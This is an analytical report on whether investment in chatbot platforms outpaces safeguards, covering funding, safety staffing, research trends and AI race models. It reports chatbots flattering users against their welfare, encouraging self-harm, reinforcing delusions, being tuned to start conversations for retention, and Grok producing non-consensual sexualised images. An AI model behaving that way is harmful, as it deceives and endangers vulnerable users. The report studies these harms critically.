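# Is Investment in Chatbots Moving Faster than Their Safeguards?

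## What the question asks and how it could be answered

A chatbot platform is a service that lets the public converse with an AI model in everyday language. Some platforms are general assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, which people use to look things up, draft documents and write computer code. Others, such as Character.AI and Replika, offer companion chatbots, which act as a friend, a romantic partner or a fictional character. Both kinds run on a large language model, a program that has learned patterns from an enormous body of text and builds each reply by predicting which words are likely to come next. Chatbots are hard to make safe in large part because developers can steer such a model but cannot know in advance what it will write to a particular person.

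ChatGPT opened to the public in November 2022. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the Virginia legislature's commission on technology and science (JCOTS), cites a 2026 Pew survey in which about half of American adults said they use chatbots and a quarter said they do so almost daily. Companies distinguish companions from assistants more sharply in their marketing than users do. In a 2025 British survey of teenagers who use AI companions, ChatGPT was the preferred "companion", at 78%.

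### Income, backers and harms

Platforms sell subscriptions, bill businesses for use and, increasingly, carry advertising. *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* (Belli, 2026) points out that ChatGPT already shows ads to some users. Advertisers pay for attention, so a longer conversation is worth more to the company. Subscribers on a flat fee pay the same however long they chat, and every reply uses computing power, so heavy users can be less profitable unless the attachment behind their heavy use also keeps them from cancelling.

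The platforms are funded partly by venture funding, which investors put into private companies in return for shares, and partly by the stock market, where Anthropic first sold shares in November 2026. Google and Meta can also use profits from their older businesses.

The harms vary widely. Some chatbots have encouraged users to hurt or kill themselves. Others have reinforced delusions, agreeing with a false belief until the user lost touch with the people who might have corrected it. Some users become dependent on a chatbot and withdraw from friends, and sexual content has reached minors. Chatbots have also given bad advice. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, mentions people who fired their lawyers or went against their doctors on a chatbot's word. Some of these cases are now in court. JCOTS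 connects several of the harms with sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter and agree with users at the cost of truth or their welfare. It also warns that there is little evidence so far of cause and effect across the whole population.

### The argument in four links

One recent statement of the worry comes from Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2026), in *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?*, who write that steady spending on chatbots "outpaces the regulatory and technical safeguards" that would keep their harms in check. They attach no figures to the sentence, and taken literally it is hard to see what the figures would be, since dollars and safety rules have no common unit. The claim becomes testable once it is spelled out as a story about how money ends in injury:

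1. Investment creates pressure to grow.
2. That pressure changes release dates and product design.
3. Products go out with weaker safeguards than they would otherwise have had.
4. People come to harm before the law catches up.

In this report, safeguards are either technical or legal. A technical safeguard is a test, filter, training method, age check or monitor that a company uses to prevent harm. A legal safeguard is a binding rule, a regulator's power or a liability that makes a company prevent harm or pay for it.

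The step from investment to growth pressure is the easiest to illustrate. According to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026), which relays Wall Street Journal reporting, OpenAI ended November 2026 with about $50 billion in annualized revenue. That was roughly the same as two months earlier and 20% less than it had hoped for. The company lost $13.5 billion on its operations in the latest quarter, and investors were hesitating ahead of a public share sale. A company in that position has to show growth, but the growth doesn't have to come from heavier chatbot use. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026) describes a reported push for short-term revenue instead of more users. OpenAI could meet that demand by selling cybersecurity tools to companies, which would not lengthen teenagers' conversations with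 chatbots.

So the claim that pressure shapes chatbot design needs its own evidence. *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, cites leaked documents showing that Meta was teaching its chatbots to start conversations unprompted to "improve re-engagement and user retention". The documents show a commercial motive, but they are weaker evidence about investment, because Meta's large advertising business gave it the same motive long before it had chatbots.

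As evidence of weaker safeguards, critics mostly cite the freedom companies have to release undertested products. Belli, who co-founded Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, observes that chatbot companies run their own safety tests, choose the method and define what counts as harmful behaviour. Americans for Responsible Innovation adds that no US federal law specifically requires them to test for harm to children. This leaves open whether companies have released undertested products, and whether they would have tested more with less money at stake.

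The last link also has a weakness, because the lack of a chatbot statute doesn't mean that no law applies. Courts can apply older rules on negligence or defective products to a chatbot from the day it is released. Those rules may let a family collect compensation after a death but do little to prevent deaths.

### Who makes the argument and who rejects it

The legal scholar Gaia Bernstein (2026) argues in *From Bans to Recalls* that no company can make its companion chatbots safe on its own, because it would lose users to rivals that did not. Belli points to social media companies, which built their business models before regulators arrived, and says that chatbot companies under pressure from investors now hold far more intimate information about their users. Americans for Responsible Innovation distrusts voluntary promises because a company can quietly drop them when they get in the way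 of growth.

ITIF takes nearly the opposite view of the law and thinks legislators are rushing. It counted almost 100 state chatbot bills by August 2026, and it objects to age checks and bans copied from social media rules that did not work there either. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, another think tank, told Pluribus News in *Rising concerns over AI chatbots prompt legislative action* that conflicting state laws would limit competition, innovation and speech. Both institutes also signed a letter against a Senate chatbot bill, saying it would endanger families' privacy. R Street reposted the news as *Tech-backed think tanks join on letter opposing Senate chatbot bill*, a headline that identifies some of the signatories as tech-backed.

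These two camps disagree less than they seem to. ITIF accepts that child suicides and other recent events show a clear need for effective rules, and it favours requiring chatbots to refer suicidal users to crisis services. It objects to the speed and form of legislation. It says little about whether investors' money made the products worse, which is Bernstein's main concern.

An objection to that part comes from economic theory. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) analyzes a theoretical market in which businesses that build on an AI model bear costs when it misbehaves, so they pay its provider more for a safer one. In that market, competition among those businesses generally raises spending on safety. This result directly challenges Bernstein when the customer is a company that pays for failures, but less so when the customer is a lonely fifteen-year-old who may prefer the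 chatbot with fewer restrictions.

### Level, trend and cause

People who say that investment is outrunning safeguards usually treat three claims as one: that safeguards fall short of what today's risks require, that they are falling further behind, and that investment is the reason. Any of these could be true without the others. For instance, safeguards could be poor but improving, or they could be getting worse because the technical problem is hard rather than because of investment.

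Supporting the level claim requires a standard and a test against it. High failure rates in realistic crisis conversations across widely used products would support the claim, while consistently good results under independent testing would count against it. There are still few measurements. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) states that no existing benchmark tests companion apps and general assistants in identical conversations. That may be slightly overstated, since JCOTS describes a 2025 exercise that tested 25 chatbots of both kinds on simulated adolescent health crises, but a single exercise is a limited basis for judging safeguards.

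*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also provides indirect evidence. It lists methods that researchers still need to develop, including ways to measure and prevent sycophancy and trials of mental-health effects in which a product reaches users gradually, as a new drug does. This suggests that these are not yet dependable safeguards. But every research agenda consists of unfinished work, so this one does not show how dangerous the products on sale are.

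Showing a trend requires the same measurement on at least two dates. Comparing speeds is the usual shortcut, but it can mislead. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines C as the typical interval between consequential changes to a system in use, and R as the time it takes to assess a change and put an adequate response in place. Safeguards lag when C < R. According to the paper, this inequality does not establish that the gap is widening, or even that safeguards fail, because existing restrictions may already cover a change and a company can postpone release until the response is ready.

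A hypothetical example shows why. Suppose a company makes a consequential change every 100 days and a regulator needs 300 days to deal with each. If the regulator's staff can work on several changes at once, about three will be awaiting an answer at any time, and the lag will stay steady. If they must finish one change before starting another, the backlog will grow by two every 300 days. If one well-drafted rule covers every version, there may be no backlog.

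Quick model releases are a popular illustration of AI outpacing the law. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) notes that OpenAI launched GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 fewer than 100 days apart, and raises the concern that laws written for old risks will miss new ones. This will sometimes happen, but a duty to refer suicidal users to a helpline applies to GPT-5.1 exactly as it did to GPT-5, so counting versions overstates the problem for at least some harms. There is also evidence of fast legal action, since *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026) describes the regulatory response to companion chatbots as "unusually rapid".

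The causal claim is the hardest to establish because nobody can observe what safeguards the same company would have had with less money behind it. In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, Tappin urges people who ask whether chatbots do harm to add "Compared to what?", and the same question applies here. Internal records showing that managers cut a test short to meet a funding or launch deadline would be good evidence. So would a pattern of safeguards weakening after companies take investment, or of the companies under the most financial pressure testing least. Finding that the best-funded platforms have the strongest protections and poor, obscure apps the weakest would count against the claim, since investment can also pay for safety staff and testing.

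### Why law tends to come late

Much of the vocabulary of this debate comes from two older ideas that were not originally about chatbots. One is the pacing problem, which the law professor Gary Marchant, quoted in ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018), describes as "where the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation". *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) sets out the problem at length. It argues that fields such as computing and genetics were advancing at exponential rates while legislatures, agencies and courts had become slower, so regulations tend to reflect an earlier state of the technology.

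One of Marchant's examples comes from air-pollution law and involves no intelligent machines. The US Congress tied clean-air deadlines to a particular ozone standard, even though the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to update ozone standards periodically. When the standard changed, the deadlines stopped making sense. A static rule caused the problem, and more foresight in the drafting would have avoided it.

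In the book's introduction, Andrew Askland responds to the objection that law can wait until a technology is nearly ready for use. He argues that lawmakers learn more easily if they follow a technology from early on, and that technologies get "locked in" as other systems come to depend on them, making alternatives that were once available difficult or impossible to adopt. JCOTS extends the pacing problem to science, because careful studies of chatbot harm also take longer than a product cycle, and companies hold much of the data.

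If law trails most new technologies, a pattern known as the pacing problem, it would probably have trailed chatbots even if the industry had been modestly funded. The pacing problem is therefore at least as much a rival explanation for late law as it is support for the critics' case.

The Collingridge dilemma concerns capital more directly. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, stated it in *The Social Control of Technology* in 1980, in a passage that Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Early in a technology's life, society could still control it but knows too little about its harmful consequences to justify doing so. Later the harm is clear, but by then control is "costly and slow". Collingridge still thought control was possible, and he wanted decisions that people could correct cheaply and several technical options kept open at once.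 Genus and Stirling explain that many small units allow more flexibility than a few very large ones that depend on specialised, capital-intensive infrastructure.

Investment can therefore also lead to weak safeguards without a rushed launch. Spending on data centres commits companies, suppliers and customers to a particular kind of product. Ghosh and colleagues describe a similar process, in which alternatives become harder to reach and people use chatbots more heavily as capital and talent gather around them.

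The dilemma fits chatbots only in part, because software lets a company change a safeguard quickly once it decides to. Character.AI, for example, stopped minors from holding open-ended conversations in 2025, after years of allowing them. The difficulties that take longer to resolve are human and commercial. JCOTS reports that users who have grown attached to a chatbot can suffer grief and distress when an update alters its personality, so even a change made for safety may hurt the people it is meant to protect.

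### Measuring the delay

Governance lag is the time between a technology's mass use and the first binding safety rule made for it. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026), a paper about robots, defines the term more broadly as the delay and mismatch in capability between a measurable change in deployment and an institutional response able to deal with the consequences. Under Liu's definition, a new enforceable obligation or the opening of a formal regulatory review ends the lag, but public statements and preliminary consultations do not. A review would not count under the narrower definition because it binds nobody.

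Even after we settle what counts as a safeguard being in place, the answer can depend on when we start measuring the delay. For example, a hypothetical chatbot launches in March 2030 and reaches 5 million weekly users in March 2031 and 50 million in March 2032. Newspapers report the first serious injury in September 2032, and a law requiring crisis referrals takes effect in September 2033.

| Clock starts at | Delay until the law takes effect |
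|---|---|
| Launch | 42 months |
| 5 million weekly users | 30 months |
| 50 million weekly users | 18 months |
| First reported injury | 12 months |

A critic could say that the public went unprotected for three and a half years, and a legislator could say that the state acted within one year, and both would be correct. Starting the count at mass use avoids blaming lawmakers for ignoring a product that hardly anyone had tried, but someone still has to choose the threshold for mass use, and in this example that choice alone changes the result by a year. Comparisons between technologies are of little use unless they apply the same kind of threshold to each.

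The end date can also mislead. Suppose the hypothetical law covers only products sold as companions, while most users confide in a general assistant. The measured lag would end with that law, even though most of the people at risk would still be unprotected. Liu makes the same point about robots, noting that a government may respond quickly to the deployments it can see and still have a large lag if only a small share of deployments are reported.

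## Money, staff and research papers compared

Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Microsoft expect capital expenditure of $720–740 billion in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a running tally of their financial reports. Capital expenditure is spending on lasting assets, which for these four now means mainly data centres and chips. The tally also shows that they spent over $210 billion in the third quarter alone, which is 84% more than a year earlier and equal to 84% of their spending in all of 2024. That means they spent about $250 billion in 2024, so their annual spending will have almost tripled in two years if they keep to their plans. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) adds SpaceX, which owns the Grok chatbot, for a total of up to $828 billion.

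Most of a sum like that probably doesn't pay for chatbots, so it shouldn't be compared directly with the budget of a safety team. Epoch AI, in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. Together, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta probably used less than half. The rest runs cloud customers' own software, image and video models, and the systems that choose posts and ads for Instagram. OpenAI's share also covers research and coding tools, so conversations with the public account for only part of it. A better figure for OpenAI alone is the $50 billion that its president, Greg Brockman, testified it would spend on computing in 2026, triple the amount for 2025.

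Venture funding is a more direct measure of investment in chatbot companies. Crunchbase, a database of start-up deals, counted $510 billion worldwide in the first half of 2026, compared with $440 billion in all of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic received $217 billion of the 2026 total, or 43%, according to SiliconANGLE's *Global venture funding hits record $510B in first half* (2026). PitchBook, a rival database, and the National Venture Capital Association counted $412.7 billion for American companies alone, Axios (2026) reports. Crunchbase's regional shares imply about $390 billion for American companies, so the two American totals differ by about 6%.

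Adding venture funding to capital expenditure can count the same dollar twice. For example, OpenAI raises money from investors and pays a cloud company for computing power, and the cloud company builds another data centre because of that contract.

Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time on 19 November 2026, raising $81 billion at $83 a share in the largest first share sale on record. The company sold about 956 million of the 980 million shares, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*, so it received roughly $79 billion and earlier shareholders received the rest. The shares closed that day at $97.17, valuing the company at about $1.75 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

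Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus that Anthropic had to publish before selling shares, found that the company had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion. It took in $3.9 billion more cash than it paid out in the first half of 2026. On those figures Anthropic looks under far less financial pressure than OpenAI, which had a quarterly operating loss of $13.5 billion. But Anthropic has promised to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power. Its cash and the proceeds of the share sale cover about a quarter of that, and customers or further investors will have to supply the rest. This commitment is a more specific source of pressure to grow than the size of any funding round, and it would exist even if shareholders were willing to wait indefinitely for returns.

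### Companion apps need little capital

Very little of this money goes to companion chatbots. *The State of Consumer AI* (Bellomo and Waldock, 2026) sorts venture deals from the year to early March 2026 by type of product. Companies in the "AI companions & chatbots" category raised $138.4 million in 16 deals. Those in "Research labs & answer engines" raised $66.4 billion in 31 deals, about 480 times as much. Funding for the labs had doubled in a year, while funding for companions had fallen by 7%.

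Companion apps' sales are small too. All generative AI apps took in about $5 billion from mobile in-app purchases in 2025, so companion apps must have earned less than that through app stores. Some also sell subscriptions on the web. By comparison, Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

Companion apps receive comparatively little investment, yet they have attracted some of the quickest regulation in the field. A developer doesn't need a data centre to write a character that says it misses the user, so a cheap product can have that feature as easily as an expensive one. The simplest version of the critics' causal claim, that more capital means more danger, therefore fits badly when we compare one kind of company with another.

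Heavy investment in the labs still makes companion apps cheap to build, even if nobody invests much in the apps themselves, because a small company can rent a model that a richer company spent billions on training, or download one whose developer has released it publicly. The product categories also overlap, since the British teenagers who named ChatGPT as their preferred companion were using a product that PitchBook would file under research labs. A twelve-month window also leaves out earlier spending, such as Google's 2024 deal with Character.AI.

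These complications suggest a different remedy from the one for a company rushed by its investors. If the problem is cheap access to powerful models, slowing investment today would do little about the models already available. Setting conditions on who may rent a model, and for what, might do more.

### Counting the people who work on safety

In March 2026 the columnist Parmy Olson wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that investment in safety roles looked "like a rounding error" beside the money for more powerful systems. As Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* summarises her numbers, about 373 of the more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI were full-time safety staff, or 3.4%.

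Olson did not disclose how she decided whom to count. Alignment researchers try to make a model pursue the goals its developers intend, red-teamers attack it to find its faults, trust-and-safety staff deal with abuse and with users at risk, and policy staff write rules and talk to governments. A count based on the first two groups could easily leave out the people who decide how a chatbot responds when a teenager mentions suicide.

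The percentage also depends on which employees are counted, since a company's payroll includes lawyers, salespeople and accountants. If a quarter of the 11,000 employees did research, a hypothetical share, 373 safety staff would equal about 14% of the researchers. Olson's basic point holds up better than her percentage, because doubling the count would still leave safety staff below 7% of the workforce. But the figure doesn't show whether that is too few, because nobody has established how many people it takes to make a chatbot safe.

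Job advertisements give a rough idea of where the companies are growing. Denain and Hutcheson (2026) found in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* that sales and related work made up 31% of Anthropic's open roles in early March 2026, up from 17% a year before. At OpenAI the share had risen from 18% to 28%. Research of every kind made up 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. Advertisements describe vacancies, not existing staff, and one advertisement can lead to ten hires or none, so they can't show that safety teams shrank, but they do show pressure to sell. Much of the new hiring was for engineers who help business customers use AI, which has little to do with keeping lonely people talking to chatbots.

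Outside estimates suggest that the number of safety workers is rising. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the field had about 400 full-time workers in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025. The number of technical researchers doubled from 300 to 600, while the number of people in non-technical work such as policy rose from 100 to 500. Total growth was about 40% a year, which is quick for a profession but slower than the growth in the four large companies' capital expenditure, at about 70% a year between 2024 and 2026.

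Companies' own figures for the share of spending or computing power they set aside for safety would be better evidence than any outsider's headcount. The best-known such figure comes from a promise OpenAI made in 2023 to give its new superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people, 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Fortune (2024) reported that the team never got the resources it was promised, and OpenAI disbanded it within a year. An announced share is therefore weak evidence of what a company does later, unless somebody outside can check it.

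Total research spending is not a measure of safety spending. Anthropic reports spending nearly all its revenue on research and development and expects that share to fall to 65%, according to SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure*. The total includes work to make Claude safer and work to make it more capable, so the share spent on safety could change without changing the total.

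### What the growth in safety papers means

The trend in research papers is more hopeful. At three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the number of accepted papers about AI safety rose from 9 of 2,701 (0.3%) in 2019 to 999 of 11,979 (8.3%) in 2026. These counts come from a language model that classified all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 by their titles and abstracts.

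The number of safety papers grew 111-fold, from 9 to 999, while the total number of papers grew about 4.4-fold, from 2,701 to 11,979. Safety's share of papers therefore rose about 25-fold, from 0.3% to 8.3%. That share is still low, but its growth is evidence against the claim that safety is falling further behind.

The 111-fold increase in safety papers since 2019 starts from only nine papers, so a small error in that count would change it greatly. If the model missed nine safety papers that year, the true increase would be half as large. Counting from 2023 avoids this problem, and safety papers still grew about tenfold by 2026, from 101 to 999, while all papers grew 1.8-fold. Safety's share of papers rose from either starting year, provided that the model applied the same standard to each year.

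But the critics compare safeguards with money, not with other research papers. Converting the counts to yearly figures brings the comparison closer to their claim.

| What grew | Earlier figure | Later figure | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure, four large companies | About $250 billion (2024) | $720–740 billion (2026, planned) | About 70% |
| AI safety papers, three conferences | 370 (2024) | 744 (2025) | About 100% |
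| Full-time AI safety workers | About 400 (2022) | About 1,100 (2025) | About 40% |

The number of safety papers has grown faster than investment, but the number of people working on safety has grown more slowly. There are already more papers for 2026 than for 2025, even though those from NeurIPS had not yet been added. The periods compared don't match exactly, and the count of workers is one person's estimate, so the size of the gap is unreliable.

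One likely reason for the difference is that most new safety papers come from researchers outside the organisations that specialise in safety. Five of the nine safety papers in 2019 had a link to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of the 954 available in full in 2026. A university researcher who writes one safety paper adds to the count of papers but may not appear in an estimate of full-time safety workers.

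The big laboratories also contribute less of this research than their wealth might suggest. Google DeepMind's researchers appear on 107 of the roughly 2,300 safety papers, OpenAI's on 74 and Anthropic's on 51. Together, the three companies contributed to at most about a tenth of the papers. The boom in papers is therefore good news about what scientists choose to study, but weak evidence of how chatbot companies use investors' money.

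The 111-fold increase is even less informative about people in distress, and shows almost nothing about whether chatbots have become safer for a suicidal teenager. The largest group of safety papers, 657 of 2,328, concerns interpretability, the attempt to understand what goes on inside a model. Another 457 concern alignment training, and 199 concern safeguards. None of the 17 subjects in the classification covers users' mental health or emotional dependence, although one covers the welfare of AI systems and has two papers. Some relevant work may be classified under other subjects, since a paper on sycophancy could count as alignment training or as truthfulness, which the classification treats as separate from safety. Psychologists and doctors also mostly publish elsewhere.

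The companies' own publications seem to be a better guide to their priorities. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke collected 59 research posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, and had a language model judge from each title whether the work was about safety. The share of safety work was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at DeepMind and clearly falling at Anthropic, which has the strongest reputation for safety of the three.

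Readers soon found problems with the analysis. Anthropic puts many of its safety posts on a separate website that Finke had not searched, so some of the decline may come from where the company publishes. DeepMind publishes a lot of natural science, which lowers the safety share of its papers without reducing its work on chatbot safety. The most damaging objection is that all three companies keep secret most research that would help rivals build better models but publish safety research more freely, so safety makes up a larger share of their publications than of their work. Finke accepted that the data needed improvement, and had already warned that the link between publications and what they are meant to measure is doubtful.

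Even a company that wanted to publish an exact safety budget would have trouble deciding which spending counts as safety. Alignment training teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, but also to follow ordinary instructions, and few people would pay for a model that couldn't do that. A company might reasonably book the computing power for a filter that checks every message as a cost of serving customers. Depending on such choices, the same company could report a tiny safety budget or a large one.

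Safety spending also need not keep pace with spending on data centres, because one good crisis-referral feature can serve a hundred million users for little more than it costs to develop for one million. A falling share of spending would be worrying if each new product needed fresh tests and companies weren't paying for them. The most useful figure would therefore be the amount of testing per release, which neither payrolls nor conference proceedings record.

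### How investors respond to harm

Investors could close some of the gap by refusing money to careless companies or charging them more for it. The Grok image scandal of January 2026 shows how hard it is to tell whether they do. People used the chatbot to make sexualised images of others, allegedly including children, without their consent, and regulators in several countries began inquiries. In the same quarter, Grok's developer, xAI, raised $20 billion, according to CryptoRank's *Q1 2026 Shatters Venture Funding Records*.

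The timing doesn't prove that xAI's investors were indifferent to the scandal, although it looks that way. Investors usually agree on terms well before a funding round closes, so xAI's backers may have committed before they knew how bad the scandal would be. To show indifference, we would need to know that they could still have withdrawn or asked for a lower price, and chose not to.

SpaceX's share sale is easier to interpret than earlier events because the buyers had a written warning. xAI became part of SpaceX, which then prepared to sell shares to the public. In the prospectus, SpaceX described Grok's "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode as designed to be "more candid, direct, or less reserved" (PC Gamer, *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk*). It also warned that inquiries into sexually abusive AI images could cause it to lose access to certain markets, "which has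 occurred in the past" (The Star, *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market*, 2026). Investors still bought $75 billion of the shares in June, at a price that valued SpaceX at $1.77 trillion.

SpaceX had set aside $530 million for possible losses in court. *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, attributes the reserve to the images, but *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* shows that the Grok complaints account for only part of it. Even the whole reserve was only 0.7% of the money SpaceX raised and 0.03% of its value. Investors may have considered the harm carefully and concluded that it would cost them almost nothing. SpaceX also launches rockets and sells satellite internet, so its share price is a poor measure of what they thought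 of Grok.

Economists define an externality as a cost that falls on people who did not make the decision that caused it. When Grok edits a woman's photograph to undress her, the harm to her appears in SpaceX's accounts only if she, or a regulator acting for her, makes the company pay. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that prospectuses in general list AI's risks to shareholders but omit its risks to everyone else. In Anthropic's filing, Chakravorti found one passing mention of people relying too heavily on AI and no mention of people losing skills. Chakravorti proposes that the company file a second document on risks to the public.

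Anthropic wrote at length about the first kind of risk. The risk section of its prospectus was more than four times as long as Meta's, which ran to 15,600 words, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). It includes the possibility that AI poses "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The shares still rose 17% on their first day. Companies have to disclose risks, and a long list protects them from later complaints that they hid something, so readers learn little from it about which dangers the company thinks likely.

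Investors react strongly when spending threatens returns. On 30 October 2026 the companies in the Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology shares, lost over $1 trillion in value. Quiroz-Gutierrez attributes the fall partly to the cost of AI infrastructure and partly to a poor forecast from the chipmaker Intel. Four of the five largest spenders had paid out more cash in the quarter than their businesses brought in. Some shareholders would now like the companies to slow down, for reasons unrelated to safety, which complicates the idea that shareholders always want more and faster investment. The fall doesn't show that investors care about cash and ignore harm, because a $1 trillion worry about spending and a lawsuit over one product are such different shocks.

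It is unclear whether shareholders will punish Anthropic for caution. According to SAN, if OpenAI released a stronger chatbot while Anthropic held back, analysts could call Anthropic slow and too safe, and its executives would face angry investors every quarter. Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus suggests that Anthropic is partly protected, because its founders hold a special class of share that will let them largely run the company indefinitely. Outsiders therefore can't easily replace them with people who would move faster.

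But votes don't protect them from a falling share price, and a company with $800 billion of computing to pay for may need to raise money again. Mowshowitz also thinks Anthropic understated in the filing how much it would sacrifice for safety, to sound like a normal company. If he is right, the wish to attract investors had already affected what Anthropic said, though not necessarily what it did.

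### Whether capital pays for safeguards

Companies and their supporters can answer that only well-funded companies can afford much safety work. The 16 companion-app deals that Bellomo and Waldock counted averaged under $9 million. If we assume that a safety specialist costs $400,000 a year, the average deal would pay for about 21 of them for one year and leave nothing for the product. OpenAI reportedly employs around 200. Cutting investment in the industry could leave users with more small companies that can't afford a safety team.

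Yet capital only limits how much safety work a company can do, and its managers decide how much of that it does. Mentat cites reports of two or three safety staff at xAI, which had just raised $20 billion. Even if that number misses many people, a lack of money was clearly not what held xAI back.

Anthropic's supporters can also point to its owners' plans for their gains. The seven founders intend to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price, and the company is putting 5% of its shares into a new Public Benefit Fund. With staff pledges and company matching gifts, the total could reach $156 billion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). That is an enormous amount compared with the counts of safety staff, but a charitable pledge isn't a technical safeguard. The money could go to medicine or schools and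 do nothing for a Claude user in a crisis. Most of it is also in Anthropic's own shares, so if the company delayed a profitable product for safety's sake and the price fell, the charities would lose money too.

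## Models and experiments on competition and safety

A company that delays a chatbot for more testing pays for the tests and may also lose customers to a rival that skipped them. Economists study this problem with race models, in which rivals choose between moving faster and moving more safely. The models can explain why competing companies might take less care than they would all like. Most of these models concern a catastrophe that would ruin the companies along with everyone else, such as losing control of a very powerful AI. Only part of the reasoning applies to harm to individual chatbot users.

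### Two firms and one prize

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, set out a simple race model that newer papers still build on. Teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and five quantities describe the race:

- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and µ.
- µ is the importance of capability. When µ is small, the teams are nearly equal in skill and a little recklessness can decide the race.
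- s is the safety level a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- e is enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team scores 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster.

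Suppose two firms compete with e = 1 and µ = 1, and neither knows how capable it or the other is. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time and expects a score of 0.5. If one firm then lowers s to 0.9, it gains a head start of 0.1, which raises its chance of winning to 59.5%. Its AI would now fail one time in ten, so its expected score is 0.595 × 0.9, or about 0.54, up from 0.5. The other firm's expected score drops to about 0.41, which gives it good reason to lower its own s.

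The firms stop cutting safety at s = 0.5. Each firm's expected payoff is now 0.25, half of what it was at the start, and the chance of disaster is 50%. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither firm can do better by changing its safety level alone. If one firm raised its safety to 0.6, it would win less often and its expected payoff would fall to 0.243. If it cut its safety to 0.4, its expected payoff would fall to 0.238.

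The general formula comes from comparing the gain and loss from a small cut in safety, ε. The cut raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to the team than losing. But the cut also makes the team's AI fail more often in the 1/n of races it would have won anyway, which reduces its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain equals the loss when s = µ/(en), and teams choose complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. With five firms instead of two, s falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. With two firms and half the enmity, s is 1 and there is no danger of disaster.

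Armstrong and his co-authors also found that more knowledge can increase the risk. By their formulas, the 50% risk in the two-firm example rises to about 67%, whether each firm knows only its own capability or both know everything. A later paper, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, qualifies this result. Rivals who learn that they are far apart may compete less, while those who learn that they are close may cut corners to win. Chatbot companies can look up each other's benchmark scores, so the leaders probably know if they are nearly level.

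The model's five quantities do not include investment. More money could make the race more dangerous by funding more teams, or safer by putting one team far ahead, because in the version where every team's capability is public, a leader with a large enough lead takes no risks. The model therefore supports the idea that rivalry can weaken safety, but the effect of more investment depends on which teams receive it.

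### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to estimate how strong these forces are. Gan models three identical labs, each of which can use its growing supply of computing power to serve customers, make its AI more capable, or do safety research. The model runs from when AI automates machine learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

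The labs have two reasons to go too fast. One is a commercial prize that they are more likely to win if they arrive early. A lab a year ahead of two level rivals wins it 55% of the time, compared with a third when all three are level. The other is an externality: a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three, but a lab deciding how fast to go ignores the losses it might impose on the other two. Gan compares the race with a common rule that sets the same research share for every lab to maximise their total payoff.

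| Situation | Computing power spent on capability research | Months to the end point | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| No prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |

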